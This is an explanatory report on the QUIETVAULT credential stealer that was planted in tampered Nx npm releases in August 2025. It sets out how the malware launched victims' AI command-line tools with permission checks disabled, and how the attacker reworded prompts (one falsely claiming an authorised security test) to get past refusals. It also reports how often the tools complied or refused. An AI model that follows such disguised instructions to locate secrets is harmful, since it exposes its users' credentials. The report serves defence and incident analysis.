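# QUIETVAULT: the credential stealer that used its victims' own AI command-line tools

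## What QUIETVAULT is and how it reached its victims

QUIETVAULT is a credential stealer, a program that collects passwords, keys and similar secrets from a computer and passes them to an attacker. In August 2025 it ran on the machines of people who had installed tampered releases of Nx, an open-source tool for building and managing large collections of code. Most of the program is conventional, but unusually, it looked for AI tools that the victims had installed and used them to find more files worth stealing. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz, counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public.

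The attack relied on ordinary habits of software development. JavaScript developers install much of their code ready-made from npm, a public registry of packages, and installing one package often brings in others. A package can carry a post-install script, which runs automatically once the package is installed. Developers' machines also hold tokens, which are strings that work like passwords, giving whoever holds them access to an account. A GitHub token gives access to code stored on the hosting site GitHub, and an npm token can let its holder publish new versions of a package. This was a supply-chain attack, meaning that it reached its victims through software they already trusted. The package it used, Nx, was widely installed. The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 3.5 million weekly downloads, while Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, an account on Nx's own blog, put weekly installs at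 about six million.

A large language model (LLM) produces text or code in response to a written instruction, or prompt. An AI command-line tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI, lets an LLM work from the user's terminal. *SkillGate* (2026) describes these tools as agents that plan a task and then read, write and run code on the developer's machine, often with low-risk actions approved automatically. The tool normally asks the user's permission before taking other actions, but the user, or any program that starts the tool, can turn these permission checks off.

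### Google's name and the Nx code

Google's first-hand description of QUIETVAULT is a three-sentence entry in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published on 5 November 2025. The entry appears in a table of five malware families with new AI capabilities, and the report has no separate section on QUIETVAULT. The entry describes a stealer written in JavaScript that takes GitHub and npm tokens and sends them out through a public GitHub repository (a project folder on the site). The stealer also uses a prompt and the AI command-line tools on the infected machine to look for other secrets. GTIG marks QUIETVAULT "Observed in operations" and two of the other four families "Experimental".

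That status label means somebody used the program against real targets. It doesn't show whether the AI step found anything, and the entry doesn't mention Nx or any victim.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* for the first half of 2026, whose findings concern the second half of 2025, describes a 2025 break-in at an unnamed client. It states that an unknown group put QUIETVAULT into the Nx package, where it ran as a post-install script. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the break-in and has separately described a case in which QUIETVAULT used a local AI command-line tool.

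Other evidence supports Google's identification. Google published part of the prompt from the client's case, and *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025), a study from the security company Safety, found matching wording in the last two malicious releases of the main Nx package. The repository that held the client's stolen token had a name ending in 1, and Wiz ties the same two releases to repository names with that ending. The analyses that security companies wrote in August and September 2025, mostly under the attack's other name, "s1ngularity", therefore describe QUIETVAULT, and in far more detail than Google has published.

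### How the attacker got Nx's publishing token

To publish under Nx's name, the attacker needed the npm token that Nx used for its releases. Nx stored the token as a secret on GitHub, where only the workflow that published new versions could access it. A workflow is an automated job that GitHub runs for a project. The attacker reached the token through a different workflow that seemed harmless.

On 21 August 2025, Nx's developers added a check on the titles of pull requests, the proposed changes that outsiders may submit to an open-source project. The check inserted each title, unfiltered, into a command, so anyone could make GitHub's machines run a command by writing it in a title. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) reports an estimate that Claude Code generated the check, but gives no grounds for it.

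The flaw looked minor, because the title check had no access to secrets. According to Nx's security advisory, the team understood that outsiders could run commands there but did not see how this could expose the token. Strumpflohner lists three conditions that had to coincide:

- The check ran with the permissions of Nx's own repository, not those of the outsider's copy, and it executed whatever the title contained.
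- Those permissions were too broad. The repository still had an old GitHub default that let workflows write as well as read. GitHub had moved to read-only in February 2023, but only for new repositories.
- The publishing workflow accepted a manual start, which meant that a program holding a suitable GitHub token could start it too.

The attacker used the title to run a script inside the check and took the check's temporary GitHub token. The attacker then used that token to create a branch (a parallel version of the code) in which a malicious script replaced one of Nx's own, and to start the publishing workflow on that branch. The workflow had legitimate access to the npm token, and the malicious script sent it to an outside address. Nx's protections on its main branch didn't prevent this because the attacker changed the code only on the separate branch.

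Nx received a warning before the attack. About six hours after the check was added, a post on X pointed out the flaw; Gooding (2025), in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft*, credits the security researcher Adnan Khan. The team removed the check from the main branch the next afternoon. But GitHub runs this kind of workflow from the branch that a pull request targets, and older branches still contained the flawed version. Nx believes the attacker targeted one of these branches, and its team reproduced the attack that way on 27 August. Gooding argues that the post gave attackers a head start by explaining how to exploit the bug. The timing is consistent with this, but nobody has publicly shown that the attacker read the post.

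### Nineteen releases in one evening

Google Cloud dates the injection of QUIETVAULT into the package to 24 August, while Nx dates the malicious releases to 26 August. The dates differ because, according to Nx's advisory, the attacker stole the token on the afternoon of the 24th but published nothing until the evening of the 26th. The 24th is therefore the date of the break-in at Nx, and no user could have installed the stealer from npm before the 26th.

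The table follows the advisory, in US Eastern time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 August, 4:50–5:11 PM | The attacker prepares the malicious change, opens the pull request and runs the publishing workflow |
| 26 August, 6:32 PM | The first malicious releases appear on npm |
| 8:30 PM | A user alerts Nx through a public issue on GitHub |
| 8:37 PM | The attacker publishes the last two releases |
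| 9:58 PM | A member of the Nx team notices the report |
| 10:44 PM | npm removes the malicious versions of the main package and five others |
| 11:57 PM | Nx's last publishing tokens lose their validity |
| 27 August, 5:05 AM | GitHub begins to hide the repositories of stolen data |
| 6:20 AM | npm removes the malicious versions of two smaller packages |

McCarty counts 19 malicious releases across eight packages, which matches the total in the advisory's list. The registry's timestamps show that the first eight releases went out within 47 seconds, which suggests that the attacker had scripted the job. Snyk reports eight releases, which matches the count for the main package alone.

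Accounts also differ on how long users were at risk. Strumpflohner gives four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, an analysis by the security company StepSecurity, gives about five hours and 20 minutes. Both count from the first release, but Kurmi counts until Nx cut off the compromised account, an hour after npm had taken the main package down. The advisory supports a figure of four hours and 12 minutes for the main package. Neither Strumpflohner's figure nor Kurmi's covers the two smaller packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, which stayed available for almost twelve hours.

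The attacker uploaded the releases straight to npm, so they lacked provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. Recent genuine versions of Nx had this record, so its absence was a visible warning sign. The missing record helped Nx trace the attack, but it didn't protect anyone who installed the package that evening, because npm installs packages even if they lack provenance.

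Many victims were infected without installing the malicious release themselves. Nx Console, an add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code, checked the current version of Nx whenever the editor started by installing the latest release, which triggered the post-install script. Between 6:37 and 10:44 PM on 26 August, opening the editor could infect a machine, and some people who reported infections had no project that used Nx. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) found that the malware often arrived this way and that it also ran in automated build systems. Google's client was also infected through the add-on, and the digit in its repository's name suggests that this happened in the last two hours of that period.

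The sources differ on which versions of the extension did this. Nx's advisory lists 18.6.30 to 18.65.1, while a comment Kurmi quotes starts the range at 18.63. Both give 18.66.0 as the first safe release.

### What the program did, in order

Kurmi published a complete copy of the script, in which the AI search runs before the token theft. Many summaries give these steps in the opposite order.

The script began by recording the machine's name, its operating system and its environment variables, which are settings the system passes to running programs and where developers often keep keys. It then quit if the machine ran Windows, so only Linux and macOS machines went through the remaining steps. Snyk describes this check as a way to make the program work on Windows too, but in the code Snyk published, the check ends the program on Windows.

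Next the script checked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran each one it found in turn, for up to 200 seconds, with permission checks switched off. The script prompted each tool to save a list of promising files as inventory.txt in the system's temporary folder. McCarty found at least four versions of this prompt in the 11 releases he examined. The first openly targeted cryptocurrency wallets and private keys. The second falsely described the task as an authorised security test, and the later ones used blander wording to request configuration files.

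The attacker asked the LLM only to name files, and used ordinary code to open, copy and send them. Each version of the prompt could therefore describe a task that was not itself theft, and the later versions could pass for routine housekeeping. Switching off permission checks meant the user was no longer asked for approval, but the LLM could still refuse, which is one reason this step often failed.

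The script then collected tokens without using AI, so developers with no AI tool lost theirs too. It got the GitHub token from GitHub's own command-line program, if the victim had that program installed and was logged in, and it read the npm configuration file, where npm tokens are usually stored.

The script then sabotaged the machine by adding a shutdown command to the start-up files of two common shells, the programs that interpret what a user types into a terminal. According to Nx's advisory, each new terminal asked for the system password, and the machine shut down if the user entered it. Snyk writes, less exactly, that new terminals would shut the machine down immediately. Snyk suggests that the attacker may have wanted to conceal the theft, but a password request in every new terminal seems more likely to draw attention to it.

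The script then opened each file that the AI tool had listed and added the contents to the data it had already collected. If it had a GitHub token, it used the token to create a public repository in the victim's account, with a name beginning "s1ngularity-repository", and uploaded everything there as one file. The script had encoded the data several times in base64, which writes data as plain text but does not encrypt it, so anyone who found the file could decode it in moments.

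Wiz believes the attacker exfiltrated the data this way to avoid running a server that investigators could trace. It also exposed the stolen data to anyone who found the public repositories. Wiz estimates that the repositories stayed public for about eight hours before GitHub disabled them, though the earliest could have been visible for more than ten hours, counting from the first malicious release. New ones kept appearing afterwards because copies of the package already on people's machines could still run.

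StepSecurity also ran one of the releases under monitoring, and the results support part of this reading of the code. Kurmi reports that the installation started the script, which requested the GitHub token, and that the machine then contacted GitHub, something a normal installation of the package should not do.

The sequence also limits how far a potential victim can trust a clean result. Nx's advisory tells users to look for inventory.txt and for a repository with the telltale name. Finding either is strong evidence of infection, but their absence is much weaker evidence that a machine is clean. The list exists only if an AI tool was present and wrote it to the expected place, and the repository exists only if the script obtained a working GitHub token. GitHub may also have deleted the repository before its owner saw it, which is why the advisory recommends replacing credentials even where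 no trace remains.

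## How often the hijacked AI tools did what they were told

On most infected machines, the AI step gave the attacker nothing useful. Two security companies, Wiz and GitGuardian, found this by decoding the stolen data that the malware had posted publicly. A third, Safety, reran the attacker's prompts on a test machine.

The uploads are good evidence because the script recorded the results of its AI step. The copy of the script Kurmi published shows that each upload listed which of the three AI tools the script had found, along with each tool's reply and exit code. An analyst can often tell a refusal from a technical fault by reading the reply.

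Wiz collected the data of more than 1,000 of the at least 1,700 affected users. GitGuardian (2025) is a company that searches GitHub for leaked secrets and keeps copies of material that others delete there. It listed 1,346 repositories with the telltale name and found secrets in 1,079 of them. It published its figures on the AI tools on 28 August, two days after the attack.

### From installed tool to stolen file

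The AI step worked only if the victim had a working AI tool, the LLM accepted the instruction, and the search found files worth stealing. It failed for some victims at each of these stages.

| Stage | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Tool present | About 50% of victims | 33% of systems |
| Tool configured | Frequent faults, no total | No figure |
| Instruction accepted | Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, Gemini less often | Some explicit refusals, no total |
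| File list written | No figure | 95 of 366 systems |
| Files uploaded | 250 cases, from 225 users | No figure |
| Valid secrets in those files | Under 100 | No separate figure |

Wiz reports that roughly 15% of victims had Gemini, 5% had Amazon Q, and 15% had two or more tools. For Claude, it reports only that most machines with any tool had it. The other percentages add up only if Claude was on about nine in ten of those machines, so Wiz's overall results mostly reflect how Claude behaved.

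Many of the installed tools didn't work. Wiz repeatedly saw missing or invalid logins, Claude accounts that had run out of credit, and faulty settings for connecting AI tools to other software. Sometimes Claude also required approval before it would run without permission checks, and the script couldn't give that approval.

Tools that accepted the instruction often searched in the wrong place. Gemini is confined by default to the folder it starts in, which stopped almost a quarter of its interactions. In many other cases, with all three tools, the search covered only Nx's own folder, and the script uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

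Wiz concludes that AI exfiltrated data in under a quarter of cases. It doesn't define a case, but 250 uploads with listed files, out of a sample of more than 1,000 users, fits that fraction. The total therefore seems to include victims who had no AI tool. If so, the AI tools delivered some files for up to about half of the victims who had one, although many of those files were the harmless ones from Nx's folder.

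GitGuardian's figures are lower. It counted 366 systems on which the script had targeted an AI tool, and the tool had written the requested list on only 95 of them, or 26%. Those 366 are about a third of the 1,079 repositories with secrets, which matches GitGuardian's figure for the share of systems that had a tool. If 1,079 is the right base, the AI step produced a list on about 9% of all systems in the sample.

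GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools that produced no list had refused, and some replies contained explicit refusals. A list could also be missing because the account had no credit, a workspace limit blocked the tool from writing the file, or the search hit the script's 200-second limit. If Claude's refusal rate in Wiz's data held for all 366 systems, refusals would explain about 90 of the 271 missing lists.

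Later research on a different attack found an even wider gap between how often the attack failed and how often the AI refused. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested coding agents running on Gemini and Qwen, a Chinese family of models, with poisoned skill files, which are instructions that users add to teach an agent a task. The attack failed in 843 of 5,629 runs, but the agent explicitly refused in only 112 of those. In most of the rest, the agent either never mentioned the malicious step or mentioned it but didn't run it. QUIETVAULT's prompt was the AI tool's whole task, so the tool was less likely to skip it. Even so, the result suggests that not every failed attack should be counted as a success for the model's safety training.

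### Why the two samples don't combine

Wiz's refusal rate and GitGuardian's list count cannot reliably be treated as two parts of one calculation, nor can the samples be added together. Both companies drew on the same public repositories, so many victims probably appear in both samples and would be counted twice.

Wiz also gives its refusal rate per interaction with a tool, while GitGuardian counts systems. A machine with both Claude and Gemini gave the script two chances to get a list, and a person who ran the malicious package twice could have two repositories. GitGuardian blurs the distinction later on its page by calling the 366 systems "interactions".

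Wiz's and GitGuardian's results also conflict, and these differences don't fully explain why. The script uploaded only files named on the list, so a list must have existed in each of Wiz's 250 cases. That is more than twice GitGuardian's 95, though the samples seem to be of similar size. GitGuardian's count is earlier, and the companies may have recognised lists differently. The upload doesn't include the list, so analysts have to infer that it existed from the tool's reply or the accompanying files. Neither company has published enough of its method to show which figure is more accurate.

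Both samples also leave out everyone whose upload failed, for instance because the script found no GitHub token. Wiz notes that an unknown number of people may have run the malware without their data leaving the machine. Nobody knows whether those people were as likely to have AI tools, or whether their tools behaved the same way.

The AI step may have caused some uploads to fail. All the stolen data went into a single file, and GitHub limits file size. A tool that listed hundreds of thousands of files could have made the upload too large, leaving an empty repository. This is an inference from the code, and no company has reported checking it. If it happened often, the public data would be missing some of the machines where the AI tool followed its instructions most thoroughly.

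### How much the AI search added to the theft

Wiz found more than 20,000 files that the AI tools had selected, an average of about 80 per upload. Many uploads had only the 14 or 15 files from Nx's folder, so a smaller number must have had far more than the average.

These files contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets, or less than one for every 200 files. Most were keys for AI services (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and LangSmith) or cloud platforms (such as Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure). When Wiz published its analysis, it had seen no successful cryptocurrency-related theft, although wallets were the attacker's first stated target.

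GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets, slightly more than two per repository. The most common types were credentials for GitHub, npm, AWS and OpenAI. The script's ordinary code could collect most of these along with the tokens and environment variables. GitGuardian's total includes any secrets the AI tools found, but it doesn't separate them by how the script obtained them.

Wiz's figure of fewer than 100 secrets from the AI step covers only valid ones, while about half of GitGuardian's 2,349, or roughly 1,100, still worked when it checked them. The AI step therefore accounts for at most about 9% of GitGuardian's valid secrets, and for less than 5% of the more than 2,000 that Wiz verified. On either count, the conventional part of the program stole nearly all of the valid secrets, so a victim without any AI tool was not much safer.

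The AI step could still matter to an individual victim. The ordinary code read only one configuration file, npm's, so it would have missed a key stored in another file unless the key was also in an environment variable. A conventional file search could also have looked for such keys, so researchers disagree about what the attacker gained from using AI.

### Running the same prompts again

In September 2025, McCarty tested what happens when a tool receives the same instruction twice, which the uploads can't show. McCarty gave each of the four prompt versions, drawn from 11 of the 19 releases, to Claude and Gemini on a Mac isolated for testing. The tools ran with permission checks off, as in the attack. The test didn't include Amazon Q.

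The same instructions gave different results. One version worked with Claude in only 2 of 10 tries. Another led Gemini to search an empty folder and save an empty list. When McCarty ran it again, Gemini searched much more widely and listed about 408,000 files. In a further test, Claude listed 89 files every time, though the files it listed sometimes differed.

Claude refused one version of the prompt on every attempt, while Gemini carried it out every time. Refusals changed as the attacker reworded the prompt between releases, though Wiz's data and McCarty's tests differ on the effect of some changes.

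The 2-in-10 result is better evidence that Claude varied in where it searched than that it varied in whether it refused. McCarty treats the result as evidence that Claude sometimes ignores its safety guardrails, but in the failed run that McCarty describes, Claude didn't object to the task. It saved an empty list and reported that it had found no matching files in the folders it could access.

Workspace limits were also inconsistent. In one set of runs, Gemini wrote the list to the requested place and then reported that it wasn't allowed to write there. McCarty ran many of the tests from an empty folder, where a search confined to the workspace could find nothing. McCarty suggests that on a real victim's machine, such a search would probably have picked up credentials from the project open in the code editor. Wiz's data partly support this, but many confined searches returned only Nx's own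 files.

A single machine is a small sample, though a Mac was a reasonable choice because GitGuardian found that 85% of infected systems ran macOS. The small number of runs is a bigger problem. By a standard calculation, two successes in ten tries are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. McCarty's summary percentages also don't always match the runs described in the text. For one version, Gemini's success rate is 50% in the summary, but in the text it created the file in two of five tries.

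The test also defines success loosely, because McCarty counts any run in which the tool produces a list of files. He describes those files as potentially containing credentials, but Wiz found less than one valid secret per 200 files, which suggests that most of them would have contained none. McCarty doesn't give running times either, so some searches might not have finished within the 200 seconds that the malware allowed.

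### Refusals as a barrier, then and since

Refusals protected some victims. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* names guardrails, the safety limits that lead an LLM to refuse, as one cause of failure in this and similar attacks. But Claude refused in about a quarter of its interactions and Gemini in fewer, so defenders can't rely on refusals.

Research on other models has found the same inconsistency under more controlled conditions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on 876 harmful prompts. Each prompt was run under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, settings that control the randomness of a model's output. The model refused 83% of the time overall, but for 32% of the prompts its decision changed at least once across the 20 runs. A single test can therefore easily miss times when a model would comply.

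Models seem to refuse more consistently when the harm is obvious from the request. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 responded to small changes in prompts. Results were stable for most prompts, and neither model complied, even partly, with a request for working malware. For some other kinds of request, small changes could turn a refusal into compliance. QUIETVAULT's request for a list of files was much less obviously harmful than a request for malware.

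Wiz, GitGuardian and McCarty describe the tools as they were in August and September 2025. Nobody appears to have published a replay of QUIETVAULT's prompts with newer models. The closest later case is a tampered version of a Visual Studio Code extension, released in February 2026 under the name of the security scanner Trivy. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, confirms that the extension contained code meant to make local AI coding agents collect and send out sensitive information.

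The outcome of that attack is unknown. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the extension started five AI tools with their permission checks off, and that one version included instructions to put what they found in a new GitHub repository. Cohen found no public repository with the expected name, but possibly nobody had installed that version. In the same campaign, the attacker planted instructions for Claude Code in a project where it was reviewing proposed changes, and Claude Code detected and rejected two attempts. Instructions in an outsider's proposed changes are more suspicious than a command on the user's own machine, so these rejections don't show how Claude would have responded to the extension.

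AI developers' own tests suggest that refusals have improved, though unevenly. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests at rates similar to other recent Claude models. Both results concern requests that the testers had classed as malicious. A plain request for a list of configuration files is harder to classify, and a model that always refused it would also refuse many software developers with a legitimate reason to ask.

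## What the stolen tokens led to, and which defences would have helped

The stolen GitHub tokens led to far more damage than the files the AI tools found. Within two days, attackers were using the tokens to publish victims' private code. At one company, an intruder used a single developer's token to gain control of its cloud systems.

### Private repositories made public

On 28 August 2025, attackers used tokens from the first leak to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. The new names began with "s1ngularity-repository-" and ended in five random letters. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories across at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. Starting on the evening of 31 August, attackers used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 more repositories, all from one organisation.

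GitGuardian counts 10,767 repositories in the wave of 28 August, many more than Wiz does. Neither company explains the gap. Wiz presents its figures as minimums, so the two counts don't strictly conflict. GitGuardian refers to GitHub's public event records, which log each repository that becomes public. A count based on those records could include repositories that GitHub took down before Wiz saw them.

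Private repositories often contain passwords and keys. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of the exposed repositories, and 11,168 of them still worked, about ten times as many as in the stealer's own uploads. Wiz found that the attacker used a simple Python script for this wave and connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The wave required neither AI nor malware on the victims' machines.

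The people behind the Nx compromise may not have carried out the later waves. QUIETVAULT had left the tokens in public repositories for hours, so anyone who found them could have used them.

### Removing the data did not disable the tokens

GitHub began hiding the stealer's repositories on 27 August, but a leaked token keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it. When Wiz checked the leaked GitHub tokens on the morning of 28 August, more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the data, almost 90% were still valid. Almost 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, and by the evening of 30 August only about 5% were valid.

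Many organisations didn't know they had anything to revoke. Nx's team posted warnings in the leaked repositories, but the repositories were often in developers' personal accounts, where their employers' security teams couldn't see them. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known the attack had affected them.

If GitHub had revoked the tokens on 27 August, it would probably have prevented most of the next day's wave. At the time, GitHub's service for revoking leaked credentials in bulk handled only personal access tokens, which users create themselves. The most common secrets in GitGuardian's sample were tokens that GitHub issues to apps, which the service didn't cover until March 2026.

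More than 40% of the stolen npm tokens, almost 100, still worked when Wiz published its analysis. Some of them might have let an attacker publish malicious releases of other packages, as Nx's token had.

### From one developer's token to a company's cloud

The only detailed public account of a victim's breach covers the one Mandiant investigated for Google's client. To protect the client's identity, Google Cloud gives times relative to the infection.

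An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console add-on installed. The add-on fetched the malicious release, and QUIETVAULT uploaded the employee's GitHub token to a public repository. Later that day, an unknown group used the token to enter the client's GitHub environment. Two days after the infection, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 began exploring that environment with NORDSTREAM, a tool that extracts secrets from automated build systems by running malicious jobs on them. This gave UNC6426 the credentials of a service account, an account for automated jobs.

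UNC6426 then used a trust link between GitHub and Amazon Web Services (AWS), where the client ran its production systems. Such links let automated jobs on GitHub install new software in the cloud. AWS relies on GitHub to identify each job, then gives the job temporary credentials for a particular role. This leaves no permanent AWS password to steal, but anyone who controls the jobs on GitHub can do whatever the role allows.

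The client's role was meant for deploying infrastructure, but it could also create new roles with full administrator rights. UNC6426 created one and became an administrator less than 72 hours after the infection. It copied stored files, decrypted application keys, and destroyed production servers and databases. It also renamed all of the client's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The client noticed the activity three days after the infection and quickly removed the intruders' access.

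The new repository names followed the same pattern as those in the wave of 28 August. The client's infection almost certainly dates from the evening of 26 August, the only time Nx Console could fetch the malicious release, so UNC6426 probably began around the 28th. It may have taken part in the wider wave or copied its naming. Google Cloud doesn't link UNC6426 to that wave, and it attributes both the planting of QUIETVAULT and the first use of the client's token to an unknown group.

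Google Cloud's account doesn't show that the breach depended on AI. It says only that QUIETVAULT attempted a search with the AI tool on the employee's machine, and gives no result. QUIETVAULT's ordinary code could take the GitHub token without AI, and the later steps Google Cloud describes relied on stolen credentials and conventional tools. The report's executive summary nonetheless states that attackers used LLMs to automate credential theft and reach full control of the cloud. A short summary by Wiz also credits the AI tool with helping to collect the credentials.

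### Stopping the program before it ran

QUIETVAULT could start because npm ran post-install scripts by default. Two alternative installers, pnpm and Bun, already blocked them, according to *npm's defaults are bad* (2026). The technology blog stephane-robert.info dates pnpm's change to January 2025, seven months before the attack. npm followed in July 2026 with version 12, which runs only the scripts a project has explicitly approved, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

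This default would have stopped the attack as written, but a small change could have got around it on some machines. Semgrep's *Security Alert* explains that Nx Console also ran the copy of Nx it fetched. An attacker could therefore have put the malicious code in Nx itself. Strumpflohner reports that Nx and Nx Console now check a release's provenance before running the latest version.

A rule against installing releases less than a day old would also have kept out the malicious ones, because npm removed them well within a day. pnpm has applied a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026.

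These settings protect users only if the installer supports them. In May 2026, an Nx contributor installed a malicious package from TanStack, another open-source project, while working on a project set to wait seven days before installing new releases. Hsu reports in *Postmortem*, on Nx's blog, that the package was only 77 minutes old. The project used an older version of pnpm, which ignored the setting without warning. That version blocked ordinary post-install scripts by default, but the malicious package ran a different kind of script.

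### Publishing without a stored token

Nx has since switched from the kind of npm token that the attacker stole to trusted publishing. Under this system, npm accepts a release because GitHub confirms which job produced it. The link between GitHub and AWS works in much the same way. If Nx had used trusted publishing at the time, it would have had no npm token to steal.

But trusted publishing makes the security of the build system more important. The Nx attacker had already started the publishing workflow on a branch with altered code, and might have been able to publish from there. Attackers took a similar route against TanStack, where Hsu reports that they released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages through the project's own trusted-publishing link, so the packages carried valid provenance. A provenance check would have flagged the tampered Nx releases but not these.

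Human approval can stop this kind of attack. After the 2025 compromise, Nx began requiring a person to approve releases of its npm packages using two-factor authentication, but it didn't extend the rule to Nx Console. The TanStack malware stole a contributor's GitHub token, and on 18 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console in that contributor's name without needing a second person's approval.

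The malicious version stayed on Microsoft's marketplace for about 18 minutes and on a second marketplace, Open VSX, for 36 minutes. Microsoft counted 28 installations, but Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations. Nx was still investigating the difference when Hsu wrote. Nx Console releases now need approval from someone other than the person who starts them.

npm has also restricted tokens, but a stolen one can still be dangerous. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced the end of npm's older, long-lived tokens and a 90-day limit on new ones that can publish. That limit alone wouldn't have saved Nx, because the attacker used its token about two days after stealing it.

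Some npm tokens skip two-factor authentication so that automated jobs can use them. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), these tokens can no longer add maintainers or create more tokens. They can still publish directly, but GitHub expects to end this around January 2027. After that, a person will have to approve any release submitted with such a token.

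### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

Google Cloud recommends GitHub tokens that expire quickly and give access only to specific repositories. Limiting access would probably have helped more here than quick expiry. The wave of 28 August and UNC6426's activity both began about two days after the theft, so a token that expired after a week would still have worked. A token limited to one repository could have exposed only that repository.

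Google Cloud also advises keeping tokens in an encrypted password manager or the operating system's keychain, where a file search can't easily find them. This wouldn't necessarily have stopped QUIETVAULT, which got its GitHub token from GitHub's own command-line program. Hsu notes that any program running as the user can get the token that way, and recommends a password manager that supplies it only when a command needs it. Nx already had this practice in May 2026 but didn't enforce it, and the TanStack malware stole a token from a contributor who wasn't following it.

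Giving each account only the permissions its work requires, known as least privilege, might have prevented the worst damage to Google's client. The deployment role needed to update existing systems, but it didn't need a permanent right to create administrators. Google Cloud judges that removing this right would have significantly delayed the attacker or blocked the path completely. An alert when a build account created an administrator could also have given the client time to act before the destruction began.

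Least privilege would have helped Nx too, because its title check didn't need permission to change the repository. A new GitHub control that lets a project restrict who can trigger workflows could also have kept the attacker out. Another new protection, introduced in June 2026, probably wouldn't have helped. It stops a standard GitHub component from fetching outsiders' code by default in commonly exploited kinds of workflow, but Nx's flaw was in how it handled a title. GitHub says that no single security measure can stop supply-chain attacks.

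### Logging and restricting AI tools

Google Cloud advises organisations to monitor AI tools as closely as administrative command-line tools, and to look for unusual tasks such as listing sensitive files. Splunk, a security-software company, has a set of detection rules for QUIETVAULT, called an *Analytics Story*, that includes an alert for AI tools running with their permission checks overridden. Because the AI search ran before the token theft, such an alert could have let security software stop the script in time, though a person would have had only a few minutes to react.

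An organisation could also have learned from an alert that it had an infected machine, which most of the organisations Wiz contacted didn't know. But alerts would have missed many victims, because Splunk's listed rules rely on Linux logs, while most infected machines were Macs, and many victims had no AI tool to monitor.

Organisations can now forbid or restrict running all three AI tools without permission checks:

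- **Claude Code:** Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes a file that turns this mode off and overrides users' own settings. Administrators can place it in a protected system folder.
- **Gemini CLI:** Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* describes a setting that blocks the mode for enterprise users. It is on by default, and users can't override it locally. Individual users lost access to Gemini CLI through their consumer accounts in June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*.
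- **Kiro:** This is the new name of Amazon Q's command-line tool, as AWS's *Upgrade to Kiro* explains. Administrators can deny types of action or require approval for them, whatever the user has allowed. Kiro's documentation says the rules sit in a file that only an administrator can change.

These controls would probably have blocked QUIETVAULT's AI search as written, because the script couldn't answer a request for permission. They offer less protection against malware designed to get around them. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls the rules sent from Anthropic's servers "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device the organisation doesn't manage, a user can bypass these rules without administrator rights, so malware running as that user could too. Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* gives a similar warning about Gemini CLI's system settings file, which is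 separate from the enterprise controls.

A protected settings file on a managed device is harder to bypass, but it restricts only the AI tool that reads it. Malware with the user's rights could still search the user's files with ordinary code, or possibly bring its own AI program. None of these controls would have stopped QUIETVAULT from taking the GitHub and npm tokens.

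## How QUIETVAULT compares with other malware that calls AI models

QUIETVAULT used its victims' AI tools and accounts. The November 2025 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) listed four other malware families. Three reached an AI model by other means, and one didn't call a model at all. The difference affects who pays for the AI, who holds a record of its use and who can cut off access.

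### The other four families

PROMPTFLUX was an attempt at malware that keeps rewriting itself to evade antivirus programs. GTIG found it in early June 2025. It was a Windows script that opened a decoy installer to hide its activity and tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. It also used Google's API, which lets programs use Gemini over the internet, to request code that would get past antivirus software. One variant requested a complete rewrite every hour.

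GTIG judged that PROMPTFLUX was in development or testing and couldn't compromise a victim's device or network. The author had disabled the self-update function, though the script still logged Gemini's replies.

By contrast, APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL in real attacks against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency team calls the malware LAMEHUG. It posed as an image generator, and while the user made pictures, it sent fixed prompts to a Qwen model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The model returned Windows commands for gathering details about the computer and copying documents. PROMPTSTEAL ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. GTIG says this was the first time it saw malware query an LLM in live operations.

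Researchers at New York University built PROMPTLOCK as a ransomware prototype. It used an LLM to write the scripts it ran to search, copy and encrypt files. FRUITSHELL, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine, doesn't call a model, but it contains prompts meant to mislead security products that use LLMs to inspect code.

PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT were therefore the only two of the five that called a model in real attacks. PROMPTSTEAL's model had no access to the victim's computer, so it could only write generic commands. The AI tools that QUIETVAULT started could open folders and adjust their search to what they found. This made them more capable in principle, but they could also fail in more ways, such as by searching the wrong folder.

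### The Amazon Q compromise

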